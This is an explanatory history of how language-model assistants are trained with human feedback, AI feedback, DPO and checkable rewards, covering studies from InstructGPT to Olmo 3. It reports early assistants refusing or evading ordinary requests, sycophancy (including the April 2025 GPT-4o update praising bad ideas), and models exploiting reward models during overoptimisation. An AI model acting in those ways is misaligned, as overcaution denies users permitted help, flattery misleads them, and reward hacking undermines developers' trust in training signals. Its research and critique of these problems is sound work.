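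Some early assistants became much too cautious, and recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues blame the way they collected the data. A model can score well on harmlessness by refusing to answer. Since crowdworkers had always picked the worse response to a harmful request, the data contained little about what a very good response would be, such as one that explains the problem and tries to change the person's mind. Training on a larger share of ordinary requests partly corrected the excessive caution.

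Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic found almost no alignment tax in large models. Small models lost ability, but after RLHF those with 13 and 52 billion parameters scored higher than before on a set of standard tests when the prompt contained no examples, and about the same when it did. Anthropic did not need to mix pretraining text into RLHF to get these results. On HellaSwag, a test both companies used, scores fell at OpenAI without the added text and rose at Anthropic. The companies differed in their base models, their data and the strength of the KL penalty, and Anthropic had no separate stage of training on human-written responses, so the size of the tax seems to depend on the details of training. The gains were modest, and in programming tests a base model for code with a suitable prompt did slightly better than the same model after RLHF.

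Bai and colleagues noticed that, for much of the training, the gain in reward was roughly proportional to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, so doubling the gain required about four times the KL. This relation should hold when training changes the model's probabilities by a small amount δ, because the reward should rise in proportion to δ, but KL rises in proportion to δ². The researchers wondered whether RLHF was teaching the model new skills or concentrating it on things it could already write, and conjectured that the part of training where the relation held might correspond to the latter.

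### ChatGPT and its imitators

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free website where anyone could talk to a model. OpenAI said it had used the InstructGPT training method with different data, including conversations in which human trainers wrote both sides. The base model was a newer one from the GPT-3.5 series. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said ChatGPT had a million users within five days.

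Other developers soon offered assistants trained in similar ways. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. OpenAssistant, an open project, asked volunteers to write conversations and rank the replies. In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2, whose parameters anyone could download under its licence, and published a long report on its training. Meta had collected more than a million human comparisons and used separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, one way to handle the conflict between these goals that Anthropic had found.

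ChatGPT's popularity made RLHF famous, but it is weak evidence for the method. OpenAI had changed the base model, the interface and the price at the same time. InstructGPT, which already used human feedback, had been available to paying developers for most of 2022 without attracting nearly as much attention.

### Why the method spread

The simplest explanation for why human feedback became standard is that predicting text is a different goal from helping someone. There is strong evidence for this difference, since raters preferred the smallest InstructGPT to GPT-3, which had far more knowledge. But this only shows that a base model needs some kind of adaptation, and example responses or a good prompt can also make a model helpful.

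One reason to prefer comparisons is that judging an output is easier than writing one. In a related experiment, Askell and colleagues trained some models to imitate good outputs and others to tell better outputs from worse ones. The models trained on comparisons were much better at picking the better output when quality varied by degree, as in summarisation, but the two methods gave similar results when an output was simply right or wrong, as with a program that either works or doesn't. Responses to open-ended requests usually vary by degree, so this result favours using comparisons to train an assistant.

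Training on comparisons can also help a model give better answers than the people who write its examples. Bai and colleagues hired professional writers to produce exemplary answers, and crowdworkers preferred the assistant's answers to the writers' about 56% of the time. The researchers warn that many of the writers' questions were easy. Meta later reported that Llama 2's outputs were often as good as the responses its annotators wrote by hand, so it moved more of the annotators' effort to comparisons.

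Judging still isn't easy. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. In the earlier study of prompting, raters gave almost the same marks to models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. Askell and colleagues thought the larger model was better and that hurried raters had missed the difference.

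The computing that RLHF required was clearly no obstacle. Training the largest InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days, about 1.6% of the 3,640 that GPT-3 had taken. One petaflop/s-day is a day's computing at a thousand trillion operations per second. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' requests, spending more on this kind of training would be more cost-effective than training a larger model. They don't say how much they paid the contractors. RLHF's low computing requirements also don't explain why developers chose it over supervised fine-tuning, which took only 4.9 petaflop/s-days.

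The published preferences for InstructGPT came from paid contractors, though many accounts say that customers preferred it. The contractors judged responses to customers' prompts without knowing what the customers needed them for, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups might disagree. Customers' behaviour suggests that they liked models that follow instructions, but the first version they used was trained only on example responses, not on preference comparisons.

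Personal connections also helped. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown co-wrote the 2017 paper on simulated robots, the 2019 paper on GPT-2, and later Anthropic's papers on assistants. Jan Leike, who also co-wrote the 2017 paper, was one of the leaders of the InstructGPT team. Google's LaMDA team had much less overlap with this group and took a different route in early 2022. According to Bai and colleagues, it used supervised methods and asked people to rate single responses instead of comparing them. Personal connections explain well why OpenAI and Anthropic adopted RLHF so early, but they explain less about its spread in 2023, when any company could read how InstructGPT worked and see how popular ChatGPT was.

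There is therefore good evidence that base models needed adaptation, that RLHF improved on the supervised models of the time and that it required little extra computing. The evidence that RLHF was better than the alternatives is much weaker. InstructGPT beat the supervised model, but it was trained on rankings for 33,000 prompts in addition to the same kind of example responses, so it drew on far more human work. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reported what would have happened if the contractors had spent all of that time writing better examples, nor had the summarisation team in 2020. Ouyang and colleagues list other methods they could have tried, such as having contractors edit or criticise the model's responses, or training the model to imitate only the highest-ranked responses. OpenAI also never released a version of ChatGPT trained on example conversations alone, which might have been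 just as popular.

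## 2022 to 2026: whose preferences are recorded and what optimising for them does

A reward model learns the preferences of the people who made the comparisons, and reinforcement learning then trains an assistant to produce outputs that those people would probably choose. The developer has to decide whose choices to record and how strongly to optimise for them. Both decisions have effects that the early preference results didn't show.

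### The people who judge

Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their method for training InstructGPT fits GPT-3 to the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and themselves, and not to any broader notion of human values. The researchers wrote the contractors' instructions and settled difficult cases. OpenAI's customers also had an influence because they supplied most of the prompts, and the first people on the API waiting list were OpenAI employees.

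OpenAI chose the contractors with a screening test in which candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked outputs and wrote answers to delicate requests. It looked for people who agreed with its researchers about 75% of the time or more. For legal reasons it couldn't hire by demographic group, so it asked candidates for which groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. Nineteen of the roughly 40 contractors answered a later survey about themselves. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%. Three-quarters were under 35, none was over 64, and 17 of the 19 had a university degree.

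OpenAI had only one contractor judge most comparisons, so the data rarely showed which choices people disagreed about. A second group, hired without the screening test, agreed with one another 77% of the time, slightly more than the original contractors' 73%, so the way OpenAI picked people doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. Ouyang and colleagues also divided the contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of contractors in the training groups 72% of the time and those of contractors in the remaining group 70% of the time. The contractors' preferences were therefore fairly similar, though this doesn't show that people from other backgrounds would share them.

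In their employer's voluntary survey, 17 of the 19 respondents agreed that the pay was fair, and all were glad to have done the work. Journalists have found much worse conditions elsewhere in the industry. In January 2023, TIME reported that workers in Kenya had earned between $1.32 and $2 an hour labelling descriptions of sexual abuse, murder and torture for OpenAI through the company Sama. Some said that the work had traumatised them. Their labels went into a filter for harmful text, not into preference data. That August, The Washington Post reported that Remotasks often delayed, reduced or withheld payments to workers in the Philippines. Its owner, Scale AI, had also supplied some of InstructGPT's contractors. Such conditions can also affect the data, because people paid by the task have a reason to judge quickly, as the raters who rewarded copied summaries in 2019 probably did.

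Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, tried to record the preferences of a wider range of people. They recruited 1,500 participants, who held 8,011 conversations with language models and scored the responses. Each participant first described their background and how they wanted an AI system to behave, and a pseudonymous ID links these answers to every score they gave. Developers can therefore see who disagreed with whom, which anonymous comparisons don't show. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), which reuses the data, the participants came from 75 countries and included 300 people each from the UK and the US, chosen to match the census by age, gender and ethnicity. But all the participants spoke English and did paid online tasks through the recruitment site Prolific, so they are still far from representative of everyone these models affect.

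### Whose opinions a model gives

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) made the first large comparison of models with public opinion. It turned 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center polls of Americans into a test called OpinionQA, then compared the probabilities that models gave to each answer with the answers of 60 demographic groups. Base models came closest to people with lower incomes and moderate politics. OpenAI's models trained with human feedback shifted towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthier people, and their answers varied much less. Text-davinci-003, a successor to InstructGPT, gave more than 99% probability to approving of Joe Biden, although no large group of Americans was so unanimous.

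The shift towards educated people fits what the contractors' survey found, but the contractors may not have caused it, because OpenAI's instructions, the example answers and the choice of prompts changed at the same time. These models are also several generations old. To find the cause, researchers have to control the opinions in the training data.

Liu, Xu and colleagues did this with OpinionQA in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (October 2026). They picked 200 questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans gave answers on opposite sides of the scale. They reworded half of the questions 25 times each to make 2,500 training examples and kept the other half for testing. Then they built eleven versions of the training data, with the Democratic answer in 0%, 10% and so on up to 100% of the examples, and the Republican answer in the rest. They did the same for college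 graduates versus people who had at most finished high school, and for evangelical Protestants versus everyone else.

Liu and colleagues trained three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and OLMo 2. Every model began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), because the base models almost always chose the first option, whatever the question. Some then went through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. Some went through group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the model gives several answers to a prompt and training favours those that score above the group's average. Two of the five training paths used all three methods, in different orders. Liu and colleagues used balanced data in the earlier stages and varied the mixture in the last.

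If *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of questions on which the model gives the majority answer of group 1 and of group 2, the agreement score for a mixture with a share *p* of group 1's answers is:

$$\mathrm{Agr}(p)=\frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2}$$

The amplification score measures how much further the model leans than its data did:

$$\mathrm{Amp}(p)=\begin{cases}\mathrm{Agr}(p)-p & \text{if } p>0.5\\ p-\mathrm{Agr}(p) & \text{if } p<0.5\end{cases}$$

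After SFT on data with 60% Democratic answers, Llama's agreement score was 0.72, meaning its answers matched the Democratic ones on about 72 of the 100 training questions and the Republican ones on the rest. Amplification was therefore 0.72 − 0.60 = +0.12. With 40% Democratic answers, the score was 0.26, so amplification was 0.40 − 0.26 = +0.14 towards Republicans.

The table gives Llama's results for political party, in percentage points, averaged over the mixtures from 10% to 90%, excluding the balanced one. For the last column, Liu and colleagues started from eleven models with different leanings and tried to bring each back to an even split by varying the data in the final stage. The SFT row refers to a second round of SFT.

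| Training path | Amplification, training questions | Amplification, new questions | Starting models that no mixture could balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | +13.8 | −4.7 | 0 of 11 |
| SFT, then DPO | +17.9 | −2.0 | at most 2 |
| SFT, then GRPO | +11.4 | −5.5 | at most 2 |
| SFT, DPO, then GRPO | +0.2 | −10.5 | 4 of 11 |
| SFT, GRPO, then DPO | +17.3 | −4.1 | 3 of 11 |

Average amplification on the training questions was positive in 44 of the 45 combinations of model, topic and path. It remained when the researchers added five times as many general-knowledge questions to the SFT data, and when they started from fully post-trained models. On new questions the models still leaned towards the group with more examples, but usually by less than the data did. Amplification also mostly disappeared when models wrote out their reasoning before answering.

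Some of the amplification arises because the test records only the model's most probable answer. A model that learned the 60/40 split perfectly, giving the Democratic answer a probability of 0.6 on every question, would have an agreement score of 1.0. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with the full probabilities. Amplification fell, most of all for SFT, but every path still showed some.

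Even that check may overstate the effect, because it measures how close a model is to the two groups' survey answers, and on many questions the groups were not far apart. Suppose 55% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans choose an option. A model that gives it a probability of 0.6 has exactly matched a 60/40 mixture, but 60% is higher than even the Democrats' figure, so the formula gives the model the highest possible Democratic score. The experiment is good evidence that a modest imbalance in the data can become a large one in the single answer a user sees, but weaker evidence that the underlying probabilities overshoot the data.

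It is also unclear how much of what the models learned counts as a value. When Liu and colleagues reversed the order of the options, the models' leanings usually reversed too. A model trained to pick "3" for a question about whether something is harmful had apparently learned to favour the number more than the opinion beside it. Models with ordinary post-training were also sensitive to the order.

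### Why balanced data may not undo a preference

A second round of SFT on roughly balanced data removed every initial leaning, while DPO on balanced data had almost no effect. The formula derived earlier for the ideal result of preference training with a penalised reward predicts this difference, although Liu and colleagues don't use it to explain their results.

In SFT the best a model can do is match the data, so half-and-half data pulls it to even odds from any starting point. In DPO the ideal result depends on where the model started. Let ρ₁/ρ₂ be the odds between the two groups' answers before training and π₁/π₂ the odds afterwards. If a share *p* of the comparisons favours group 1, then:

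$$\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_2}=\frac{\rho_1}{\rho_2}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

When *p* is 0.5, the second factor is 1 and the odds don't change. Liu and colleagues set β to 0.1, so when *p* is 0.6 the factor is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. A model that started with even odds would then give the majority's answer 98% of the time. By the formula, overcoming starting odds of 99 to 1 takes 61% of the comparisons favouring the other side. The Llama models that had learned only one party's answers needed roughly 60% to 70%.

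GRPO was worse at reversing strong leanings. When Llama had learned to give only Republican answers, it kept giving them even after a final stage that rewarded only Democratic ones. GRPO compares the eight answers that the model gives to each prompt, and if all eight are the same, none scores above the average and the model learns nothing.

The reward in this experiment also shows why maximising a score can erase a minority view. For each prompt, a program drew the Democratic answer as the target with probability *p* and rewarded only answers that matched the target. With *p* at 0.6, always giving the Democratic answer yields an average reward of 0.6, while reproducing the 60/40 split yields 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. A perfect optimiser would therefore never give the Republican answer. GRPO's amplification was mild here only because training stopped well before the model reached that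 point.

A balanced score can also hide what a model learned earlier. Liu and colleagues told models to disregard their instructions and choose the answer of the party they leaned away from. Models that had been balanced throughout switched on 58% of the questions, while those that had first learned one party's answers and then been brought back to balance switched on only 5% to 7%. These figures are rough because they come from groups of two to four models, but they suggest that a test of current opinions can miss how resistant those opinions are to change.

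The leanings also passed weakly to other models. The researchers trained smaller models to imitate the answers that politically or religiously slanted models gave to ordinary tasks, such as school mathematics problems. The slanted models differed from each other by 63 percentage points on average in how often they sided with group 1, while the models trained on their answers differed by only 1.5 to 5.6 points.

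### When the score rises and the quality falls

Maximising a reward is a problem when people disagree, but it can also go wrong when they agree, because a reward model only approximates their judgement. The heavily optimised Reddit summaries of 2020, with their repeated misspellings, had already shown how bad the results could be. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) systematically measured this decline in quality.

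"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" (2022) used one reward model, called the gold standard, in place of human raters, because human ratings for so many outputs would have cost too much. The gold standard supplied the comparisons for training other reward models. The researchers then optimised language models against these newly trained reward models and checked the results with the gold standard. The new reward models' scores kept improving long after the gold standard's scores had begun to fall.

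The gold score followed a simple curve. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and its starting point, then Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, give the formula for reinforcement learning as:

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data it was trained on. The gold score peaks at *d* = *e*^(*a*/*b* − 1). If *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.3, the score has risen by about 2.2 when it peaks at a KL divergence of about 55. It returns to its starting value at a KL divergence of about 400 and falls below that value with further optimisation.

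Larger language models gained less from optimisation than smaller ones but didn't exploit the reward model any more. A KL penalty, though widely used, raised the reward model's score for a given distance from the starting model without measurably improving the gold score. In this setting, the penalty mainly limited how far training went, so a developer might do as well by stopping earlier.

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but Rafailov and colleagues found the same rise and fall when GPT-4 judged the outputs, and the same formula fitted well. Correcting for length didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse. Developers would most like to know how much extra human data moves the peak. Gao and colleagues varied the amount but found no clear law for its effect, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out.

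### Flattery

Some errors in a reward model are hard to notice because the people who judge the responses make them too. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The assistants praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it, and often abandoned correct answers when the user asked whether they were sure. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions after being challenged this way.

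Sharma and colleagues then examined the comparisons that Anthropic had collected for training. Agreement with the user's stated beliefs was among the best predictors of which response people chose. People usually preferred a truthful correction to a false answer that flattered the user, but they sometimes chose the flattering answer, especially when it was well written. Feedback was only part of the cause, since some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, perhaps because the human conversation used in pretraining contains plenty of polite agreement.

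The best-known case involved ordinary users' feedback. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon posted examples of it praising bad ideas and endorsing dangerous decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the main reward signal that limited sycophancy. The new model had done well on the standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

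This is evidence against the idea that a wider group of judges would fix preference training. ChatGPT's users were a far broader group than 40 contractors and were judging answers to their own questions, yet training on their ratings made the model worse in a way that many of them disliked once they saw it. A thumbs-up records how an answer feels at the time, so it can't show whether the advice turned out well a month later.

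Withdrawing one update didn't end sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving someone. In experiments with 1,604 participants, people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better. Training on such ratings will tend to make models more sycophantic unless developers measure and penalise sycophancy separately.

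### Fewer different answers and misplaced confidence

Reward training also makes outputs more alike, because under a weak KL penalty even a small difference in reward greatly changes the relative odds of two outputs. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Robert Kirk, Ishita Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) found that RLHF helped models handle unfamiliar inputs better than SFT did, but substantially reduced the variety of their responses to any one prompt. This matters little to a user who wants a single good summary, but one who asks for twenty ideas for a novel may get minor variations on a single idea.

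The same sharpening can distort a model's confidence. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers to which it assigns a 70% probability are right. Pretraining encourages calibration because the cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies. Rewarding good answers does not, because if an answer is 70% likely to be right, the model gets the most reward on average by always giving that answer.

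In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy on part of a multiple-choice exam rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 after it. Much of this loss of calibration may be reversible. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) found that raising the temperature largely restored the calibration of one of Anthropic's models after RLHF, so the model had kept most of the information about which answers were doubtful.

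In newer experiments, Liu and colleagues measured models' confidence on a scale from 0 (all options equally likely) to 1 (certainty). When exactly half of the training answers came from each party, a model should have given two options about equal probability. Confidence was below 0.25 after SFT alone, about 0.7 after SFT and DPO, and above 0.9 after SFT, DPO and GRPO. Models that reasoned before answering had confidence near 1 whatever the mix of answers. These results show current methods turning evenly divided data into near certainty, though they don't test calibration in the usual sense because an opinion question has no right answer.

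### Are preferences the right target?

Even with better sampling and weaker optimisation, the goal would still be to satisfy preferences, which *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues is a mistake. A preference only ranks options, and very different values can produce the same ranking. Someone who chooses the gentler of two replies about a failing business may care about kindness, distrust the harsher reply's facts or want to hear that the business will recover. A comparison records the choice but not the reason, even though the reason affects how a reward model should score new replies.

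Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that every value fits on one scale. A person may have no settled view on how much honesty to trade for comfort, but a reward model gives every reply a number, and those numbers imply a rate at which one can be traded for the other. They would instead have AI systems follow standards that suit their role, such as assistant, and that the people affected could negotiate and accept. We expect something similar of doctors, whose duties don't depend on which advice a patient would rate most highly.

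People who train assistants can reply that preferences may be a useful training signal without being a theory of value. Ouyang and colleagues wanted to show that the method could fit a model to the preferences of a chosen group, and did not claim that their contractors, their customers or they themselves were the right group. Most people also want roughly the same thing from a summary or a translation. Any alternative must also produce a signal that can be used in training. Standards for a good assistant, for example, still require a person, or a model imitating human judgement, to decide whether a particular reply meets them.

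This reply is convincing for moderate training on tasks where people broadly agree. Gao and colleagues' curve supports it, since optimising for an imperfect score improves real quality up to the peak. But the curve depends on there being one true score to measure against, and there isn't one for a question that divides Democrats from Republicans. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that no single system can match everyone's preferences at once. They suggest that different groups could have models fitted to their own values, though one group's model would still affect people who never agreed to it.

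## 2022 to 2026: AI feedback, written principles and checkable rewards join human ratings

Human comparisons are slow to collect, and a model trained on them also learns the raters' mistakes. Between 2022 and 2026, developers therefore began using language models to compare outputs according to written principles, and programs to check answers in mathematics and coding. Developers still pretrain a general model and then adapt it, but much less of the feedback used to adapt it now comes directly from people.

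### Constitutional AI

Anthropic had used about 44,000 human comparisons to make its first assistants harmless, and some of them became evasive. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) tried to train a harmless assistant without any human labels for harm, using instead 16 principles they wrote and called a constitution.

The method starts with a model that RLHF has trained only to be helpful, so it complies with most harmful requests. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. The software then instructs the model to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its reply, and the model writes that hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. Next, the software instructs the model to rewrite the reply without the harmful content, and the model advises against hacking. The researchers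 keep only the original request and the revised reply as a training example.

They repeated the critique and revision four times for each of 182,831 prompts, drawing a principle at random each time. People wrote 42,496 of the prompts and a language model wrote the rest. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions and on ordinary helpful replies. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and large models revised about as well without them.

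In the second phase, the fine-tuned model writes two replies to each harmful prompt, and another model judges them instead of a person. The judging model receives the conversation, both replies and one of the principles, such as choosing the reply that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The probabilities it gives to the two options become the label. Bai and colleagues trained a reward model on 182,831 of these comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, then used reinforcement learning as before. They call this reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

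In most of these experiments the judge was a base model, so it had learned what a wise or polite person is like from its pretraining text. Pretraining can therefore influence an assistant through the judge as well as through the network that becomes the assistant.

Crowdworkers found the new assistant less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than assistants trained on human labels for harm. It was almost never evasive. But the researchers had told these crowdworkers to prefer replies that explained an objection over evasive ones. The older labels came from workers who weren't given that instruction and had rewarded evasion. Part of the improvement may come from this change in instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that a model judges harm better than people do.

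Written principles make the goal easier to change. When the assistant became too accusatory, the researchers could rewrite some principles instead of collecting tens of thousands of new labels. Principles are also easier to inspect, since no one can read 44,000 comparisons and summarise the preferences in them. But the reward model was still imperfect, and too much training against it led the assistant to add phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to hostile prompts.

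### Direct preference optimisation

Constitutional AI replaced some of the judges but kept the reward model and reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to remove both and still train on comparisons. Their method, DPO, starts from the ideal solution of the KL-penalised objective, which gives each response *y* to a prompt *x* the probability:

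$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\rho(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

As before, ρ is the starting model, *r* is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. *Z*(*x*) is a sum over every possible response, which is far too many to compute. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the two models:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every response to a given prompt. In the Bradley–Terry formula only the difference between two rewards matters, so the term cancels. The probability that a judge prefers *y*ᵥ to *y*ₗ is then:

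$$P(y_v\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_v\mid x)}{\rho(y_v\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\rho(y_l\mid x)}\right),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

No reward appears in this equation. A developer can therefore put the model in training, π, in place of π\* and adjust it until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the data:

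$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_v\mid x)}{\rho(y_v\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\rho(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Before training, the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1, and training makes the preferred response 150 times as probable and the rejected one 1/150 as probable. The difference in brackets becomes 1, the predicted probability of the judge's choice rises to 0.73, and the loss drops to 0.31. For a response of 100 tokens, a factor of 150 is an average change of about 5% per token.

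DPO needs only a fixed set of comparisons and a second, unchanged copy of the starting model. A developer no longer has to train a reward model, generate responses during training or manage an unstable reinforcement learning run. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or outperformed reinforcement learning with PPO at summarising and single-turn dialogue.

This simplicity has drawbacks. The model learns only from responses already in the dataset, so it gets no feedback on new mistakes it makes as training changes it. The loss also depends only on how probable the preferred response is relative to the rejected one, so training can reduce the loss by making both less probable, as long as the rejected one's probability falls proportionally more.

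### Rewards that a program can check

For some tasks, a program can check whether an answer is right, so preferences aren't needed. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses such a program in place of a reward model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek on its reasoning model, includes a suitable problem, which asks for the sum of the real solutions of √(*a* − √(*a* + *x*)) = *x* when *a* is greater than 1.

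$$\sqrt{a-\sqrt{a+x}}=x$$

Squaring twice removes the roots and gives *x*⁴ − 2*ax*² − *x* + *a*² − *a* = 0. This new equation has four real solutions, and they add up to zero because it has no *x*³ term. A model that stops here will answer 0. But three of the four don't satisfy the original equation, and the correct answer is the one that remains:

$$x=\frac{\sqrt{4a-3}-1}{2}$$

When *a* is 3, for example, *x* is 1, and √(3 − √4) is indeed 1.

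The prompt includes an instruction to put the final answer in a fixed place, such as a box. A program extracts the answer, compares it with the stored one and gives a reward of 1 or 0. If the program can do algebra, it will also accept √(*a* − ¾) − ½, which equals the stored answer but is written differently. The program doesn't check the working, so a model that reaches the right answer through a mistake gets the full reward.

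Suppose the model tries this problem 16 times and gets it right 4 times. Under GRPO, DeepSeek's algorithm, attempt *i* with reward *r*ᵢ gets the advantage:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so training reinforces each correct attempt with a weight of +1.73 and discourages each wrong one with a weight of −0.58. The model's own correct attempts serve as examples, so no person has to write a solution.

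Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) named RLVR in *Tülu 3*. They trained Meta's Llama 3.1 base models with SFT, then DPO, then RLVR on mathematics and on instructions that a program can check. The table shows how their largest model, with 405 billion parameters, scored after each stage.

| Test | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH: competition problems | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |
| GSM8K: school mathematics | 93.6 | 94.2 | 95.5 |
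| IFEval: instructions that a program can check | 82.4 | 85.0 | 86.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2: replies compared by a language model | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 |
| PopQA: recall of facts | 55.7 | 55.4 | 55.5 |

DPO greatly improved the model's replies to general requests but made it worse at competition mathematics. RLVR more than made up for that loss. Recall of facts hardly changed. The two methods improved different things, which is a good reason to use both.

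### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek relied much more heavily on checkable rewards. It trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, directly from the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base, without using example responses. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required places. Training took 10,400 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, or about 5 million attempts in total.

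During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of several answers. The responses also grew much longer and included more checking and more alternative approaches, although the reward did not directly favour any of this. While working on a problem involving square roots, an intermediate version broke off its algebra, wrote that it had reached an "aha moment" and started again. Researchers still disagree about whether such training creates new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable.

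R1-Zero was a poor assistant. It mixed English and Chinese in the same piece of reasoning, was hard to read and did less well at writing and open-ended questions. DeepSeek therefore trained the released model, R1, in four stages:

1. SFT on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning.
2. Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, plus a reward for the share of words in the intended language. The language reward slightly reduced performance but made the reasoning easier to read.
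3. SFT on about 800,000 examples. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that its researchers later updated to cover R1, describes these as a mixture of the best outputs from the previous stage and data for tasks other than reasoning.
4. Reinforcement learning on all kinds of requests, with checkable rewards for reasoning and reward models for the rest.

DeepSeek trained the reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 comparisons made by another language model, DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair of responses four times, with their order assigned at random, and DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear difference. The company trained a separate reward model for safety on 106,000 responses labelled safe or unsafe.

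DeepSeek used these preference rewards in only the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. With more steps, the model tended to exploit the reward model, which is consistent with Gao and colleagues' curve. DeepSeek avoided reward models for reasoning tasks for the same reason. A program that compares an answer with the correct one is much harder to exploit, so developers can optimise for its reward for far longer.

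Checkable rewards also reduce the need to keep a model close to its starting point. The KL penalty had kept models close to guard against outputs that a reward model scored wrongly. When DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, it used only a small penalty and replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so the penalty no longer tied the model to the original base model.

### Olmo 3, stage by stage

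Few developers publish everything they use for training. The Allen Institute for AI is an exception. It released the data, code and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 models (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). The table shows the training stages for Olmo 3 Think, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters.

| Stage | Amount of data | Source of the training signal |
|---|---|---|
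| Pretraining | 5.5 trillion tokens | The next token in web pages, academic papers and code |
| Midtraining | Two runs of 100 billion tokens, later merged | The next token in selected text, problems, instructions and worked reasoning |
| Long-context training | 100 billion tokens | The next token in long documents and midtraining data |
| SFT | 2.25 million examples | Responses, almost all from other language models |
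| DPO | 200,000 pairs | The contrast between a strong and a weak model's responses |
| Reinforcement learning | About 105,000 prompts | Checking programs and a language model as judge |

In the version with 7 billion parameters, midtraining used less than 2% as many tokens as pretraining but raised the average score on a set of mathematics tests from 23.5 to 59.8. The midtraining data included instructions and written-out reasoning to prepare the model for later stages.

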